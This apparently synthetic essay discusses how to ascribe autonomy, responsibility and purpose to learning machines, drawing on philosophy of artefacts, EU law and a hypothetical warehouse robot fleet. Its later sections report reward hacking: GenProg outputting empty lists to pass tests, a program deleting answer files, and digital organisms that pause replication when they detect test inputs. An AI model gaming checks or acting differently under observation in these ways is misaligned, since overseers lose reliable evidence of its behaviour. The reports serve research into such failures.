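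However, a clear assignment of responsibility is not always fair. In their introduction, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić summarise research showing that staff often cannot effectively control highly automated plants. Because routine operation runs without them, they do not gain the experience they would need when something unexpected goes wrong. A supervisor in this position may hold the mandate and answer for damage that she could neither have foreseen nor prevented. This is a different form of Matthias's worry, because someone is formally responsible but lacks the control that would make it reasonable to hold her responsible.

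### Two machines under the same mandate

A relational account seems unable to describe obvious differences between machines. Suppose a hospital gives two courier robots the same task, permissions and supervisor. One calls for help at every closed door, while the other works all night without help. Under Ferreira's definition, both are delegated to the same extent, because a mandate is either in force or not. An engineer trying to measure how well each robot works without help would reasonably complain that the definition leaves this out.

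Ferreira replies that the second robot has more operational self-sufficiency, a property that both delegated and autonomous agents can have. This is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues called self-sufficiency in the Mars rovers. The hospital can record what each robot manages without help in an engineer's profile, and who holds the mandate in a separate entry. Schulz-Schaeffer's analysis also partly distinguishes the robots, since the first leaves more of the steering to the staff.

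This reply works, but it means accepting that part of what people call autonomy does belong to the machine, under the name of self-sufficiency. It is then unclear why "autonomy" should refer to authority instead. One response is that autonomy is a family-resemblance concept. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have no one feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those among relatives. A self-governing city, a robot that needs no help and a machine that nobody can recall might be related in the same way. That would explain why each of the four views seems right about some cases. It would not help a court decide whether a new machine was autonomous, because almost anything resembles one of these cases in some respect. The court would still have to decide which resemblance mattered. If the question was who should pay for damage, authority would be a better choice than self-sufficiency.

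### Who can recall the fleet

The warehouse fleet is a delegated system because the operator gives it tasks and can withdraw them. It would still be one if it rewrote all its routing rules overnight. It is also a delegated agent if following a fixed score counts as judging what matters, but that is doubtful.

Ferreira's measure of "agency loss" helps with the idle robots. In a simplified form, it is

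L = V<sub>J</sub>(b<sup>J</sup>) − V<sub>J</sub>(b\*)

where b\* is what the fleet did, b<sup>J</sup> is the best thing it had authority to do, and V<sub>J</sub> is the value of each as judged by the mandate rather than by the fleet's own score. Suppose the mandate is to shorten delivery times. If the best use of the robots on a given night would have saved customers 100 hours of waiting, and the fleet saved them only 60 by parking near the chargers, the loss is 40 hours. The availability score might show no loss at all. But if the operator had asked for robots that were always ready, the same parking could be exactly what the mandate required.

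If the contract allows only the developer to edit the score, the operator can recall the robots but cannot change what they optimise for. Authority over the fleet is then split, and the manager may have to answer to customers for a choice she has no power to change.

A speaker who follows the relational view should call a machine "autonomous" only if nobody still has authority over it, and describe any other machine by saying who can change its task and who would notice if it went wrong. The manager might say that the fleet plans its own routes, that she can recall it at any time, and that only the developer can change its score. A customer whose parcel is late would then know to complain to the manager, who would know to call the developer.

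## Whether a system that changes keeps its developer's purpose

When the warehouse manager calls about the idle robots, the developer has to decide whether their idleness is a fault. If the fleet's purpose is still to shorten delivery times, the developer should probably correct it. But if its purpose is now to keep robots ready, the fleet is working properly and a correction would make it worse.

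The four views of autonomy lead to different answers about whether a system that changes keeps its developer's purpose, and each relies on some idea of where an artifact's purpose comes from. Philosophers have developed such ideas mostly for simpler things, such as hammers and can openers.

Purpose is usually discussed in terms of function. A thing's proper function is the effect it is supposed to have, so it malfunctions when it fails to produce that effect. A car carries people and also makes noise, but it is broken only if it cannot carry people.

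### What the maker intended

On the simplest account, a thing is for whatever its maker meant it to do. Risto Hilpinen defends a version of this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999). He says a maker has in mind an "intended character", a description of the object that includes the features she thinks matter for its purpose. For a hammer, these usually include weight but not colour. The finished object also has an actual character, which always includes many more features than the description.

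Hilpinen asks how well an object matches its developer's description, how well the description suits the developer's purpose, and how well the object suits that purpose. An object can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a developer specified a delivery fleet that keeps improving its availability score, because she expected this to shorten delivery times. The fleet does improve the score, so it matches her description. But if deliveries have slowed, her description did not suit her purpose, and so the fleet doesn't either. On this account the mistake is in the design, and the fleet has not malfunctioned.

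Amie Thomasson makes intentions even more important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry, *Artifact*, she holds that an object belongs to a kind of artefact only if it results from a largely successful intention to make something of that kind. The maker also needs a substantive idea of what such things are like, which can include how people should treat them as well as what they do. For example, people normally wash and reuse a sponge but throw a paper towel away. On this view, a fleet of delivery robots could not become a reserve fleet just by learning to wait, because nobody set out to make a reserve fleet.

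On the maker's account, therefore, a finished machine keeps the purpose its maker intended, and anything else it does is a failure or an accident rather than a new purpose. Hilpinen does allow anyone to evaluate an artefact by a purpose its maker never considered, and an owner can look for new uses. Hilary Kornblith objects that once people stop using a kind of artefact as its maker intended, the users' idea of it seems decisive.

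It is hard to say when a developer has finished making a learning system. Hilpinen goes by the maker's final intentions, which may change while she works. A developer who sells the fleet and stops adjusting it can no longer change its purpose, but perhaps one who keeps adjusting it for years after delivery is still making it and can still do so.

### The plan passed on to users

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, think that functions depend on a more basic notion, the use plan. A use plan is a series of actions by which a person reaches a goal with the help of objects, such as filling a coffee pot with water and a filter with ground coffee. Designing mainly consists of constructing such a plan and communicating it to users. An object's function is the capacity that helps to explain why the plan works. People must also be able to justify their belief that the object has this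 capacity, so it is not enough for a designer to hope that it does.

An object can gain a purpose in this way without any physical change. An occasional high dose of aspirin relieves pain, and a low daily dose helps prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas say the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other.

They distinguish proper use from other uses. Proper use follows a plan with social standing, typically because recognised designers constructed and communicated it. A screwdriver that bends when someone uses it to open a paint can has not malfunctioned. Malfunction is possible because a person can follow the recognised plan and still not reach its goal.

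The warehouse manual presumably tells the operator to enter her orders, read the log and expect faster deliveries. If she follows the manual and deliveries slow down, the fleet has malfunctioned. The fleet would gain a new purpose if someone worked out how to use waiting robots for urgent orders and taught the plan to others. It cannot give itself a new purpose by rewriting its routing rules, because that doesn't communicate a plan to anyone.

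But the fleet might lose its purpose this way. The developer tested the fleet before she sold it, and her tests justified the operator's belief that it would shorten deliveries. After months of revisions, the fleet no longer follows the rules she tested. If nobody has tested it since, the belief may no longer be justified, and then nobody is entitled to ascribe any function to the fleet. Houkes and Vermaas do not discuss this case, but this seems to follow from their requirement. It is a good reason to keep testing such systems after release.

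### A history of copying

Ruth Millikan gives a single theory of purpose for hearts and can openers. On her account, a thing's direct proper function is the effect that led people or nature to reproduce earlier things of its kind. Can openers are for opening cans because people kept making them to do that. A can opener too rusty to work is still for opening cans, so malfunction is easy to explain. A new purpose usually takes time to develop, because makers have to start copying the thing for a different effect.

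A new invention has no ancestors from which to inherit a function, so Millikan adds derived proper functions to her theory. In one of her examples, a chameleon's skin turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has had before. The mechanism that produced the shade has the function of matching the chameleon to its surroundings, so the shade is for camouflage. In her theory, human intentions similarly have the function of producing things that achieve what the person intended, so a failed prototype of a can opener is still for opening cans.

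The chameleon helps explain how a routing rule that nobody wrote can have a purpose. If the revision procedure has the function of producing rules that shorten deliveries, then the rule that parks robots by the chargers has that purpose too, and is failing at it, just as a shade of brown meant to hide a chameleon fails when it makes the animal easier to see. But perhaps developers have copied this procedure from one product to the next because it raises scores, whatever the scores measure. In that case its function is to produce rules that raise scores, and the parking rule is working as it should because it raises them.

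The rule also has a short history inside the fleet, which keeps the rules that raise availability and drops the others. If this counts as selection, the rule's function is to raise availability, even though the fleet's is to make deliveries. A part can have a different function from the whole. A car's brakes are for stopping, for example, but they help people travel safely, whereas the parking rule may be working against deliveries.

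Beth Preston accepts direct proper functions for artefacts but not derived ones. She argues that people acquire their intentions from the same culture that reproduces the artefacts, and that nobody intends to put a plate under a potted plant except in a culture that has both. On this view, a new prototype that doesn't work has no function, so a fleet that was the first of its kind could not malfunction, which the customer who paid for it would find hard to accept. Fertility talismans are a further problem for any account that relies on successful copying, because they have presumably never worked, but it is natural to say that they are for fertility.

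### A role in a larger system

In the theory Robert Cummins developed for biology, a component's function is the causal role it plays in the system that contains it, regardless of its history. Preston uses this theory for what she calls system functions, alongside proper functions. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but in a stack it can have the system function of pressing moisture out of tofu.

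New purposes are easy to explain on this account, because one only has to put the plate into a different system. Malfunction is much harder to explain, because a component that stops contributing has no role, and nothing in the theory implies that it ought to have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, many philosophers think we can define malfunction only as a mismatch between actual and intended behaviour. We cannot infer what anyone intended from a component's present role.

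The role also depends on which system we choose to study. Parked robots, for example, may contribute nothing to ordinary deliveries but a great deal to urgent ones. An engineer needs this information to understand how the warehouse works, but a manager deciding whether to complain needs different information.

### The fleet under each account

Suppose deliveries have slowed, the operator has followed the manual, and nobody has yet decided to use the idle robots for anything.

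| Source of purpose | What the fleet is for | What has gone wrong | What would give it a new purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's intention | Shortening delivery times | The design, because the developer specified a fleet that did not suit her purpose | The developer remaking the fleet with a different aim |
| The use plan | Shortening delivery times, while users can justify expecting this | The fleet, because following the manual no longer works | Someone devising a plan for waiting robots and teaching it to users |
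| The history of copying | Shortening delivery times, if developers make such fleets for that effect | The fleet, though its parking rule may be doing what it was for | Developers making more fleets in order to have robots ready |
| The present role | Whatever it contributes to the system under study | Nothing that the theory can call a malfunction | Any change in what it contributes, even if nobody notices |

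The fleet currently has the same purpose under the intention, plan and history accounts, but the accounts differ on who can change that purpose. If the operator starts promising her customers a robot at any moment and teaches her staff how to provide one, the fleet has a new use plan, but its maker's intention stays the same. Its history will differ only when developers start building fleets for businesses like hers.

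Only the account based on present roles lets the fleet acquire a purpose without anyone deciding on it. If waiting robots happen to speed up urgent orders, then speeding up those orders is their function, even before the manager has looked at the log. The account is therefore a poor guide to what she can demand of the developer.

### The coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett imagines a coin detector whose purpose changes while its insides stay the same. The detector is part of an American soft-drink machine, and it enters a state he calls Q when it accepts a US quarter. Sometimes it also enters Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless metal disc. This is an error only because the people who built and use the detector want it to recognise quarters. Physically, a quarter detector that makes mistakes is no different from a perfect detector of quarters and slugs.

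Someone then moves the detector to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The detector accepts the same coins as before, but its job is now to detect quarter-balboas, so a US quarter counts as a slug.

It is less obvious when the purpose changed. Dennett agrees with Millikan that this depends on selection. If the holder of the Panamanian soft-drink franchise chose the detector because it could recognise quarter-balboas, the detector is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived in Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and its new purpose begins when somebody notices that it is useful and starts using it. In Dennett's example, the detector's counter shows more than 1.4 million earlier coins, and he thinks the answer would be the same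 even if nobody reset the counter.

The fleet is almost the reverse case, because its rules have changed a great deal but its purpose may not have changed at all. Together, the two cases suggest that changing a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for changing its purpose. The manager who begins to promise robots for urgent orders could, like the franchise holder, give the fleet a new purpose even if it had never learned anything.

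Dennett does not treat the franchise holder as the final authority on function, though, because the holder may be a fool. He also imagines someone who tries to make a pocket watch but produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. He thinks we judge function more reliably when we focus more on what a thing does well and less on what people have said about it. He denies that any deeper fact decides between two equally well-supported interpretations.

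The idle robots could be a poor delivery service or a good standby service, and on Dennett's account there might be no fact about which they are. This is plausible for a machine found in a field, but less satisfactory for one that somebody bought, because the buyer and seller usually agreed on what it was supposed to do. That agreement gives the buyer a reason to complain if the robots don't do what was agreed, though it may not show the fleet's real purpose, if it has one.

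### The robot that guards a sleeper

In Dennett's other thought experiment, a person wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and the sleeper cannot count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed building would be simplest, but someone might decide to put a freeway through it. So the sleeper builds a giant robot with the capsule inside.

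The robot has to find energy and avoid danger without instructions. Other robots with sleepers of their own may compete for the same supplies, so it also has to judge when to cooperate. It will form goals that its owner never considered, some of which may take a century and some of which will be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

If the robot abandons its owner's interests in this way, the view that purposes come from makers implies that it is still for protecting its sleeping owner and has failed badly. Millikan's derived functions give the same result. The robot has no new use plan either, because its only user is asleep. Only the account based on present roles would readily imply that the robot is now for whatever the other robot is doing.

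A robot may pursue something other than what it is for, just as a hungry sheepdog may look for food instead of herding. We can describe both what the robot is for and what it pursues without deciding which is its "real" purpose.

Dennett uses the robot to argue about minds. Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something, as a belief or a map is. John Searle and Jerry Fodor think that people have original intentionality, whereas artefacts only derive theirs from people. An encyclopedia is about whales because people write and read it that way. On their view, the robot's plans also derive their intentionality from people, however clever the robot becomes.

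Dennett replies that we are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins has described organisms as survival machines for their genes. We exist because our ancestors' bodies preserved and passed on genes, much as the robot exists to preserve its owner, and we can ignore what would help our genes spread and decide for ourselves what is worth doing. If serving as a survival machine makes the robot's intentionality merely derived, ours is derived too. Dennett accepts this and says our intentionality is real but derives from natural selection, which is the original source if anything is, even though it has no foresight and represents nothing.

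A defender of original intentionality can reply that this argument uses "derived" in two senses. The sleeper wanted protection and built the robot to get it. Genes and natural selection have no aims, so we can't have got our purposes from them in the way that a shopping list gets its meaning from a shopper. Dennett anticipates this objection and answers that anyone who thinks eyes are for seeing already accepts that selection can favour a feature for one reason and not another, without having a mind. The defender might agree about eyes and still deny that selection settles what a person's thoughts are about. Saul Kripke, for example, has sympathy for the idea that we know directly what we mean by a word such as "plus", whereas whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer stipulated.

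In correspondence with Dennett, Fred Dretske suggested in reply that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it could not have it when it was created. At first, its internal states have only the functions that engineers assign to them. Once the machine has learned from its surroundings, some of those states could have functions that come from its own history. If Dretske is right, a machine could escape its developer's purposes by learning after release.

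Fodor found a weakness in Dretske's account. It requires a period of learning, in which a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period in which the meaning is fixed and the machine can be wrong, but nothing marks where the first period ends. The difficulty is worse for the warehouse fleet, which may revise its rules every night and never finish learning. Dennett adds that if learning could give a state its own function during one lifetime, natural selection could do the same over the history of a species.

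Dennett's argument is strong against the inference that a machine built for a purpose can have no other aims, since the same inference would apply to us. The argument does not show that any particular machine has acquired new aims, and a fleet that learns by its developer's score is a poor candidate. We also don't have to accept everything Dennett says about minds, because what a coin detector is for could be indeterminate even if what a person means is determinate.

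### Learning from results

Even if the developer and the manager agreed on a theory of purpose, the manager would still have to notice that something had changed. Christoph Hubig argues that adaptive systems, which he calls "transclassical", make this harder because they blur the comparison between the end people intended and the end they achieved. People learn from technology by making that comparison. A baker who sets her oven to 220 degrees and burns the bread has learned something about the oven, the dough or her own plan.

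This could happen if the oven adapted too, by learning to adjust the temperature to what it predicted the baker would like. If a loaf came out badly, she could not tell whether she had set the oven badly, it had changed her setting, or it had wrongly predicted the kind of bread she wanted. A good loaf would be almost as puzzling, because she might not know whether it was what she had originally wanted or her taste had changed to suit the bread the oven made.

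Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues (2019) describe a related change in technology in *Steuern und Regeln*, a yearbook that Hubig co-edits. Traditional engineering steers a process towards a result and regulates it by keeping out disturbances, so that people can expect the same result next time. Learning systems make steering and regulating harder to separate, because they produce their own steering algorithms and their record of success alters the structures that regulate them. Engineers used to treat surprises as disturbances, but people who use machine learning sometimes want a system to surprise them.

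In the warehouse, the manager might find that deliveries were slower in a week with many orders and several new employees. If the fleet never changed, she could compare that week with an earlier busy one, but with this fleet she would also have to check which routing rules were in force each time. Hubig's argument identifies a real difficulty, but the developer could address it by keeping a copy of the original rules, running it on some nights for comparison, and recording what each revision changed. It would also help if the manager wrote down what she wanted from the fleet before seeing what it does.

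### What European law does

Legislators have to decide who is responsible for a system that changes, even while philosophers disagree. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. Lawyers determine this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

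This resembles the maker's account, except that only intentions the provider has put on record count. It also resembles a use plan, because much of the evidence is what the provider has told users. If the fleet's developer secretly cared most about availability but advertised faster deliveries, the advertisement would count.

The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some level of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system can qualify even if it never changes in use. The definition also mentions explicit or implicit objectives. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that these objectives can differ from the system's intended purpose, as the fleet's probably do.

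Under the Act, a change to a system after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment and documented are not substantial modifications.

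The fleet might not be a high-risk system, and the EU's Machinery Regulation has separate rules for robots. If the fleet were high-risk, the developer could have documented in advance that it would revise its routes within certain bounds. Revisions within those bounds would leave it legally the same system. A revision outside them might require a new assessment, but it would not by itself give the fleet a new intended purpose. The intended purpose depends on what the provider has stated, so the robots parking by a charger does not change it.

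However, people can change the purpose. Under the Act, a company that alters a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. For instance, if the operator started using the fleet's software to evaluate her employees' performance, she could have many more responsibilities than she had as a customer. She would have changed the software's purpose, roughly as the franchise holder changed the coin detector's.

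General-purpose AI models fit this scheme less well, because their developers do not make them for one job. The Act defines them by their generality and ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It therefore gives their developers some duties that apply regardless of use, such as keeping technical documentation. A specific purpose often comes later, when someone builds a system on the model or puts a general system to a particular use. If that use is high-risk, the company that chose it can become the provider of a high-risk system.

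The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation and relies less on the developer's purpose. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after release.

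Under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Showing that nobody wrote the harmful rule is therefore not enough to avoid liability. Under another recital, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, in which case the law treats the product as newly released when the change occurs. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after release, so a substantial modification restarts that period.

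A customer with a late parcel could not claim under the directive, which covers injuries and certain damage to property and data, but not a missed delivery. An employee who was hurt because the fleet had learned to park robots across a fire exit might be able to claim. The court would ask whether the fleet was as safe as people were entitled to expect, without having to decide whether its purpose was delivery or availability, or whether it had a particular purpose at all.

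So the law mostly assigns purposes. Legislators chose the rule that a system's purpose is whatever its provider stated in the manual and advertisements, and they could have chosen another. They had a good reason, since a provider should not be able to escape its duties by pointing out that its product has changed itself. A court still has to find out what the provider stated, and it can get that wrong.

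Providers might respond to the rule by describing their products' purposes very narrowly. The AI Act limits this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and under the directive a manufacturer cannot ignore foreseeable uses just because the manual omits them. If the developer advertised faster deliveries, that is the fleet's intended purpose under the Act, regardless of what the fleet has learned since. She could announce a different purpose for the next version, but the operator's contract would still be for the current one.

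## What learning and evolving systems have done with the objectives they were given

A provider can fix a product's legal purpose by stating it, but what the product learns depends on the objective it is given. For decades researchers have trained or evolved programs and circuits to meet an objective, and the results show how far such systems can depart from what their developers wanted.

Many of the clearest cases come from evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, which may be random. It scores each design with a fitness function, a formula that stands for what the researcher wants, and favours high scorers as parents of the next generation. The offspring are copied from their parents with small random changes, and some combine parts of two parents. The cycle repeats, often for thousands of generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital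 Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this process to breeding the fastest horses together. The breeder must decide to breed for speed but doesn't have to know what makes a horse fast.

### Four things that can change

When a learning system seems to have departed from its purpose, one or more of four things may have changed. The warehouse fleet could illustrate each.

| What may change | Who or what sets it | Example |
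|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The system, by its current rules and what it senses | Four robots wait by the east charger tonight |
| Intermediate goals | The system, by a method its developer chose | Keep four robots there on weekdays |
| The objective the system has come to pursue | Nobody directly, since it results from learning | Stay close to the chargers |
| The scoring criterion | The developer, or anyone else who can edit it | Raise the availability score |

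A system can come to pursue an objective that differs from the score that shaped it. Suppose the fleet has only raised its score by parking near the chargers, and one day they lose power. A fleet that pursued availability would look for other chargers, but one that pursued closeness to these chargers would keep parking there. Until that day, the two fleets would behave identically. People usually have to infer this kind of objective from what a system does in new conditions.

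The developer's purpose is separate from all four, because even a score that never changes may represent it badly.

### A circuit for telling two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an early experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a physical chip. The chip had a grid of small cells, and a computer could set how each cell combined the signals from its neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits. The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1 kilohertz tone and a different one for a 10 kilohertz tone. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one, and each cell reacted about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones by itself.

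The algorithm began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played the circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

F = (1/10) × |k<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>V<sub>10</sub>|

where V<sub>1</sub> is the total for the 1 kHz bursts, V<sub>10</sub> is the total for the 10 kHz bursts, and k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are nearly equal constants. A circuit whose output never changed would score about zero, because the totals would cancel. The constants ensured that a circuit that merely passed its input straight through would also score zero. When both constants were 1, such circuits scored just well enough for the search to get stuck on them.

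The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the score did not depend on which tone produced the high voltage. At generation 1,100 the best circuit gave a steady high output only for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 2,800 the voltages had swapped. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

Digital engineers treat such cells as logic gates, which are either on or off, but the evolved circuit used continuous changes in voltage. It needed only 32 of the cells, and some of those had no wired path to the output. The circuit still got worse when Thompson held these cells at a constant value. They may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, which nobody had designed in.

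The purpose of the whole circuit is clear, because it did what its developer wanted. The purpose of the unconnected cells is harder to state. The chip's makers meant them for logic, and the experimenter had no plan for them, but they helped tell the tones apart. So a part can gain a use that nobody gave it while the whole still serves its developer's purpose.

The score also did not measure some things that a user might care about. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C. Thompson later heated it to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C, and at each temperature the output for one of the tones became unsteady. He thought nobody could reasonably expect more of a circuit that had evolved in a narrower range, though someone who had bought it as a tone detector would probably have called this a fault. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by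 about 7 per cent, and the population needed 100 more generations to recover perfect performance.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a search that produced something its developer had not asked for. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, with a frequency of 25 kilohertz. Designers usually control the frequency with a capacitor, and he hoped to do without one. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches that connected ten transistors, and a computer sampled each circuit's output 20 times over 2 milliseconds. The score was

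F = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|)

where a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest of the 20 readings, and k is a constant. A steady signal at 25 kHz would earn the most from the second term. A steady signal at 20 kHz would earn four-fifths as much, and an unsteady one would earn less. At 60 hertz and below, only strength counted, so that the hum of the 50-hertz mains supply would not pass for an oscillation.

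Layzell rewarded signal strength separately because a network of transistors is extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance. A circuit that produced only noise could still score some points for a strong signal, which gave the search a starting point.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. Layzell had guarded against mains hum, but these circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

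It is debatable whether these circuits were for receiving radio signals. Their developer wanted oscillators, so by that standard they had failed, and he had no plan to use them as radios. However, the algorithm kept them because amplifying those signals raised their scores, so under a theory that bases function on selection, their aerials were for picking up signals. We can accept both descriptions, because the search produced a part for receiving signals in a device that was supposed to generate its own.

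Other circuits also relied on their surroundings. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected, so the test instrument had become part of the circuit.

Bird and Layzell call the evolved radio "epistemically autonomous" because the experimenters had not decided which physical signals it could respond to. They know of only one earlier device like this, which Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and supplied a limited current. Iron threads grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. A user rewarded the device by giving it more current, which let more threads grow. Pask trained such a device in about half a day to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz tone.

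The radio's independence was real but narrow. It did not depend on its developer's assumptions about inputs, but it still came from a scoring rule he had written.

### Scores that omitted something

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for similar stories and published 32 of the 90 they received. In one, Karl Sims tried in the 1990s to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling gave them a high speed. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started timing it.

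GenProg was designed to repair faulty software and was scored by how many tests the repaired software passed. Given a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed because the test did not count an empty list as out of order. In a different experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers. Without them, the test gave every candidate full marks.

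People sent in these stories because the results had surprised them, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often evolved systems go wrong. It is better evidence that people still controlled the score. When the systems behaved in ways they had not intended, Sims and the users of GenProg changed their scores or tests, or ruled out certain behaviour, and eventually got what they wanted.

Charles Ofria ran an experiment with no fitness function. His digital organisms were programs that copied themselves, and the faster ones left more copies. He wanted to keep copying rates from rising, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria had overlooked that his test always used the same inputs, and mutants had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. When he varied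 the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

### Agents that learned a different goal

The score was at fault in Sims's experiment, but a system can also come to pursue the wrong objective when the score is right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with agents that learned to play simple video games by trial and error.

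In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. In training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of them mattered. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

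Such an agent often collects the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

We also need a reason to say that the agent has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path τ through a level. On one, the agent is trying to maximise some reward, and on the other, it is a device that follows a fixed policy without optimising anything. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average,

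p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) > p<sub>device</sub>(τ)

so that its path is more probable if it is pursuing a goal.

A training reward can be consistent with more than one goal. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the experimenters had meant it to look for lines or for yellow things, and the training reward would have been the same for either goal.

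A system can also keep pursuing an intermediate goal after doing so stops helping. One agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and it needed a key for each one. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task. They do not require it to represent a goal internally or to desire anything, so their definition also fits systems that nobody would say have minds. They gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns, then works out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?"

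Most of these experimenters set out to produce the failure, so their results show that it can happen, but not how often. Shah and colleagues also report cases that nobody had arranged. In one, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it lost reward and could observe the loss.

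The tree-chopping agent is the most like the warehouse fleet, because it keeps learning while in use. It earns a reward for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most of its simulated worlds, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing, and both the trees and the reward recovered. The reward rule never changed, but an inspector would have described the agent's goal differently depending on when she visited. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down, and further learning could not help.

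### Programs that rewrite themselves

Some AI agents now edit their own code. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible for most changes in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its test records, proposes an improvement and implements it in its own code, which produces a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on coding. An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because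 its descendants might do better.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included a more precise tool for editing files and a routine that attempted a problem several times and chose the best result. They also helped on a test that had not been used to select them, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. Newer language models have since scored higher, but the design is still informative because it clearly defines what the agents could change.

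The agents could change how they worked, and they chose which improvements to try, so both their behaviour and their intermediate goals varied. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the benchmark, the language model's parameters, and the rules for keeping agents and selecting parents, and the agents could not change these.

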